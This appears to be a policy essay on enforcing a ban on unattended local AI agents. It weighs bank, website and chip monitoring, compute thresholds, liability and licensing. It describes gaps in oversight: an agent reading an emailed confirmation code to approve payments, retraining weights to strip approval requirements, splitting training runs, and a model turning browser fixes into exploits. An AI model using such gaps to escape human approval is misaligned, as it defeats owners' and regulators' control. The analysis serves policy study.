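Falling costs should make local agents more practical. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost about $8 next December. The cost falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, and about fivefold a year two years later. The early fall may be faster because companies charge a premium for a new capability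 until competitors catch up. Losing that premium would not help a designer who runs an agent locally and pays for hardware and electricity instead of a provider's service.

A ban that covered only hosted agents would keep the latest capabilities off home computers for perhaps a year and off a well-equipped company's own servers for a few months.

### Who could still notice a local agent?

An agent on a private machine still depends on the organisations that published its model and made its chips, and for most useful tasks it also depends on a website or a bank.

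| Control point | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model publishers | Dangerous abilities, before release | Anything users do with downloaded copies |
| Cloud hosts | Model calls, or at least who rents powerful chips | Agents on machines their users own |
| Chip suppliers | Bulk orders of data-centre chips | Ordinary graphics cards, and smuggled or second-hand chips |
| Websites | Behaviour in an account that looks automated | Whether a person is supervising |
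| Banks | Payments that nobody has confirmed | Harm that involves no payment |
| Identity systems | Whether a registered person or device took part | Whether the person paid attention |

Publishers have the most control, but only until they release a model's weights. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot began offering the model as a hosted service on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Until the release, Moonshot could watch how customers used the model, and a regulator could demand tests. Once people download the weights, nobody can recall the copies. A publisher might train a model to require human approval, but users can retrain a downloaded copy to remove that requirement.

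In July 2026 China was considering a ban on foreign access to its most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *China Weighs Blocking Foreign Access to Top AI Models* (2026). Moonshot still released its weights in November. If China had blocked that release and others like it, users elsewhere could have switched to Amazon's Ergo, which is only about three months further behind. An American ban on open-weight releases would achieve even less on its own, because the leading open-weight model is Chinese.

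How much a cloud host can see depends on the service it sells. If it runs an open-weight model for customers, it receives every request and could look for unattended agents much as Anthropic does. If it only rents out computers, it may know little more than the customer's name, how busy the chips are and how much data passes through. With only that information, an agent that answers staff questions all day might look the same as one that pays invoices by itself. Regulators could require hosts to check the identity of large customers, but an agent may need only one chip, so its operator might be too small a customer to be checked.

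Chip suppliers know even less about what an agent does. NVIDIA's guide covers its GeForce RTX cards, which it also sells to gamers, so it cannot tell from a sale whether the buyer wants to play games or run an agent. Smugglers evade even the controls on more powerful chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that they moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

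Banks could be more useful, because a bank's checkpoint on payments also works on local agents, as long as the agent cannot reach the device its owner uses to approve payments. If the bank emailed its confirmation code, an agent with access to the inbox could read the code and enter it.

Websites have a harder task, because an agent using the designer's password looks like the designer. NVIDIA advises people to give OpenClaw separate accounts with only the access it needs. A law could require this, which would make agents easy to recognise when their users complied, but other users could still share their own passwords. A website could ask for proof of identity at login, but the designer could provide it and then hand the session over to the agent.

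None of these organisations would notice an agent that worked entirely on its owner's files. A ban could probably ignore such agents if they only sorted photographs, but they can also write malicious software without contacting a website or a bank.

### What chips and data centres could prove

Some proposals for international AI agreements would monitor computing power, which is easier to find than software. Daley works through an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computing power on certain chips, and could carry it out only under monitoring. The scheme would work as follows:

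1. National laws require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips.
2. A technical secretariat, which both countries govern, receives specified parts of those records.
3. The secretariat compares the records with lists of chips and other evidence.
4. If the figures don't fit, it asks for limited access to the site.

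Large data centres and their power supplies are hard to hide. Chips could also produce a cryptographic statement of how their owner had used them, without revealing the details of the training. Daley considers it unproven that such a system could provide evidence of compliance while protecting other secrets from a rival state trying to extract them.

The training threshold has weaknesses of its own. A developer could divide a run among several companies or countries. Better algorithms could produce the same capability with less computing power. If the amount needed fell by two thirds each year, after two years a developer could train an equally capable model with a ninth of the original amount, well below a threshold set to catch it. Models can also gain abilities by reasoning for longer when people use them, with no new training run to detect. Daley still defends the threshold as a short-term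 warning sign, partly because a large run needs so many chips and so much power that it can leave evidence before the model is finished.

That evidence comes from developing a model, and running one takes far less computing power. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations for every parameter and every token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Running the model takes about two operations for every parameter and token it processes. For a model with N parameters, D training tokens and T tokens processed in use:

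training ÷ use ≈ 6ND ÷ 2NT = 3D ÷ T

The ratio of training compute to the agent's compute does not depend on the size of the model. If the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and the designer's agent processes 10 million in a night, training took about 4.5 million times as much computing power as the night's work. A system built to detect large training runs could not detect this agent.

Monitors might detect a company that ran millions of agents in one data centre, but the chips' records would not show whether anyone had approved the agents' actions. Chips perform the same kind of arithmetic whether a model answers a user under supervision or works alone. Monitoring computing power could delay more capable models and so limit what local agents can do later, but it would be nearly useless for finding the agents people already run.

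It would also have to work quickly. Daley points out that detecting a forbidden run gives other states no advance warning if somebody has already trained and copied the model. People may start copying an open-weight model on the day it is released.

### The loop between secrecy and access

Better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Daley describes a feedback loop that begins when a laboratory fears revealing too much. A rival might learn from records of chip use how often the laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. If the laboratory withholds data for this reason, the rival becomes less certain that the laboratory is complying and asks for more access, which makes the laboratory more cautious.

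AI makes access riskier for the monitored state, because the same analysis that can find a hidden training run can also extract secrets from records that seem harmless. The state also has to consider what future AI systems might extract from records its rival has stored. Domestic opponents of a ban can exploit any remaining uncertainty, as opponents of a nuclear test ban did, and the stricter standards they demand require more access, which puts more secrets at risk.

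Daley suggests two measures to slow the loop but doesn't expect either to stop it. First, designers should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and let the monitored party check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Second, the two sides should work together to test ways of cheating, under agreed assumptions, before their negotiating positions become fixed. A panel they both trusted could publish the results without including instructions for evasion.

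A national ban on local agents could start a similar loop, with privacy at stake instead of military secrecy. Inspectors who found few violations through banks and websites might ask to scan home computers for agent software. Users would encrypt their disks or rename the program, and officials could cite the lack of evidence to justify more intrusive scans. Most governments would probably have to stop well before the scans became reliable.

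### How many violations could a ban tolerate?

Nitze's standard allows inspectors to miss violations that are too small to matter. Violations of a weapons ban can add up because one state may be responsible for all of them. If inspectors missed 10,000 autonomous drones, a single government could use them all at once. Ten thousand unattended agents on home computers would normally belong to people with no common plan, most of whom wanted help with everyday tasks such as email. A civilian ban could therefore tolerate many more undetected violations than a weapons ban, at least where each does limited harm.

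Stewart cites an Epoch AI estimate that nearly two billion agents could soon exist, although that is an upper bound and assumes that they run on cheap models. If even 1% of them ran unattended on private machines, a regulator would face almost 20 million violations.

Partial compliance would still reduce ordinary commercial harms. Suppose unattended agents made 100,000 wrong payments a year, and a ban led 80% of their owners to supervise them properly. Roughly 80,000 wrong payments would disappear, even if the regulator never found the other owners. The reduction might be smaller, because people who ignore the ban may also be more careless. A wrong payment also need not be caught within hours, since the bank can often refund it weeks later.

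For catastrophic harms, the result depends on how dangerous each evader is. If m people run such agents and each has an independent chance q of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^m

Suppose a ban reduces m from a million to 100,000. If q is one in 100 million, the yearly risk of catastrophe falls from about 1% to 0.1%. If q is one in 10,000, a catastrophe is almost certain with or without the ban. These values of q are invented, and nobody knows the real one. They show that a ban can be useful despite some evaders, even when the possible harm is catastrophic, provided that each evader is very unlikely to cause it.

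The formula also treats all users alike, which makes the ban look more effective than it would be. Someone planning an attack has the least reason to obey, and may be able to buy what the attack requires. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. A criminal could do the same on private hardware, and a regulator would have only the days before the update reached users to detect it.

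A ban on autonomy would do little to stop that criminal in any case, because an attacker can approve every command by hand and the attack will work just as well. Autonomy adds more to the danger when one person wants to run thousands of attacks at once, or when an agent starts doing things its owner never wanted. Against a determined attacker, it may be more useful to deliver security updates faster, or to use the best closed models to find flaws in the few months before open-weight models catch up.

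### A leaky ban, or liability and licensing?

Supporters of a ban can reasonably answer that most people would not bother to evade it. A local agent requires hardware, maintenance and some technical skill, while a hosted one comes with a cheap subscription. A regulator could reach most ordinary users through the three main model providers. Businesses would have trouble hiding local agents from their staff, who could report them. A ban would also let the authorities act before an agent had harmed anyone.

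But an effective ban on hosted agents could drive some users to local ones. Suppose 1,000 people run unattended agents, 950 of them through a provider. If the ban makes 850 of the provider's users stop and the other 100 move to local models, the total falls from 1,000 to 150, but the number of users no provider can monitor rises from 50 to 150. For wrong payments, that is probably an improvement. For rarer and more serious harms it might not be, because local agents have no provider to filter their requests or suspend their accounts.

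A law that made owners liable for the damage their agents caused would not require anyone to detect autonomy. A court would need to know whose agent caused the damage and what it did, but not whether anybody was watching it. A legislature could reduce the damages for owners who had a signed record of human approval, which would give people with local agents a reason to keep logs. Insurers might demand such logs too.

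Holding owners liable for damage their agents cause works well when the owner is, for example, a designer whose bank account and clients are easy to identify, but it works badly when the victim cannot trace the agent or the damage far exceeds what the owner could pay. Someone who had spent their savings on $30,000 worth of computers could not compensate a hospital for losing access to its records for a month. Compulsory insurance would help only with owners who registered their agents.

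A licence lets a regulator set conditions before any harm occurs, and it suits organisations that want to operate legally. Governments could license publishers to release powerful models, cloud hosts to run them, or companies to let agents make payments without approval. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the United States as already having a de facto licensing system for AI models. The government had not published its framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

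Of these measures, only licensing publishers could keep a dangerous model off private machines, and it would need the cooperation of every country with a capable developer. The pause that Sanders and Casar propose has the same limitation, since it could not stop Moonshot from publishing another model, and it would also leave existing downloads untouched. Licensing agents to make payments could work in a single country, because its banks could refuse payments from unlicensed agents.
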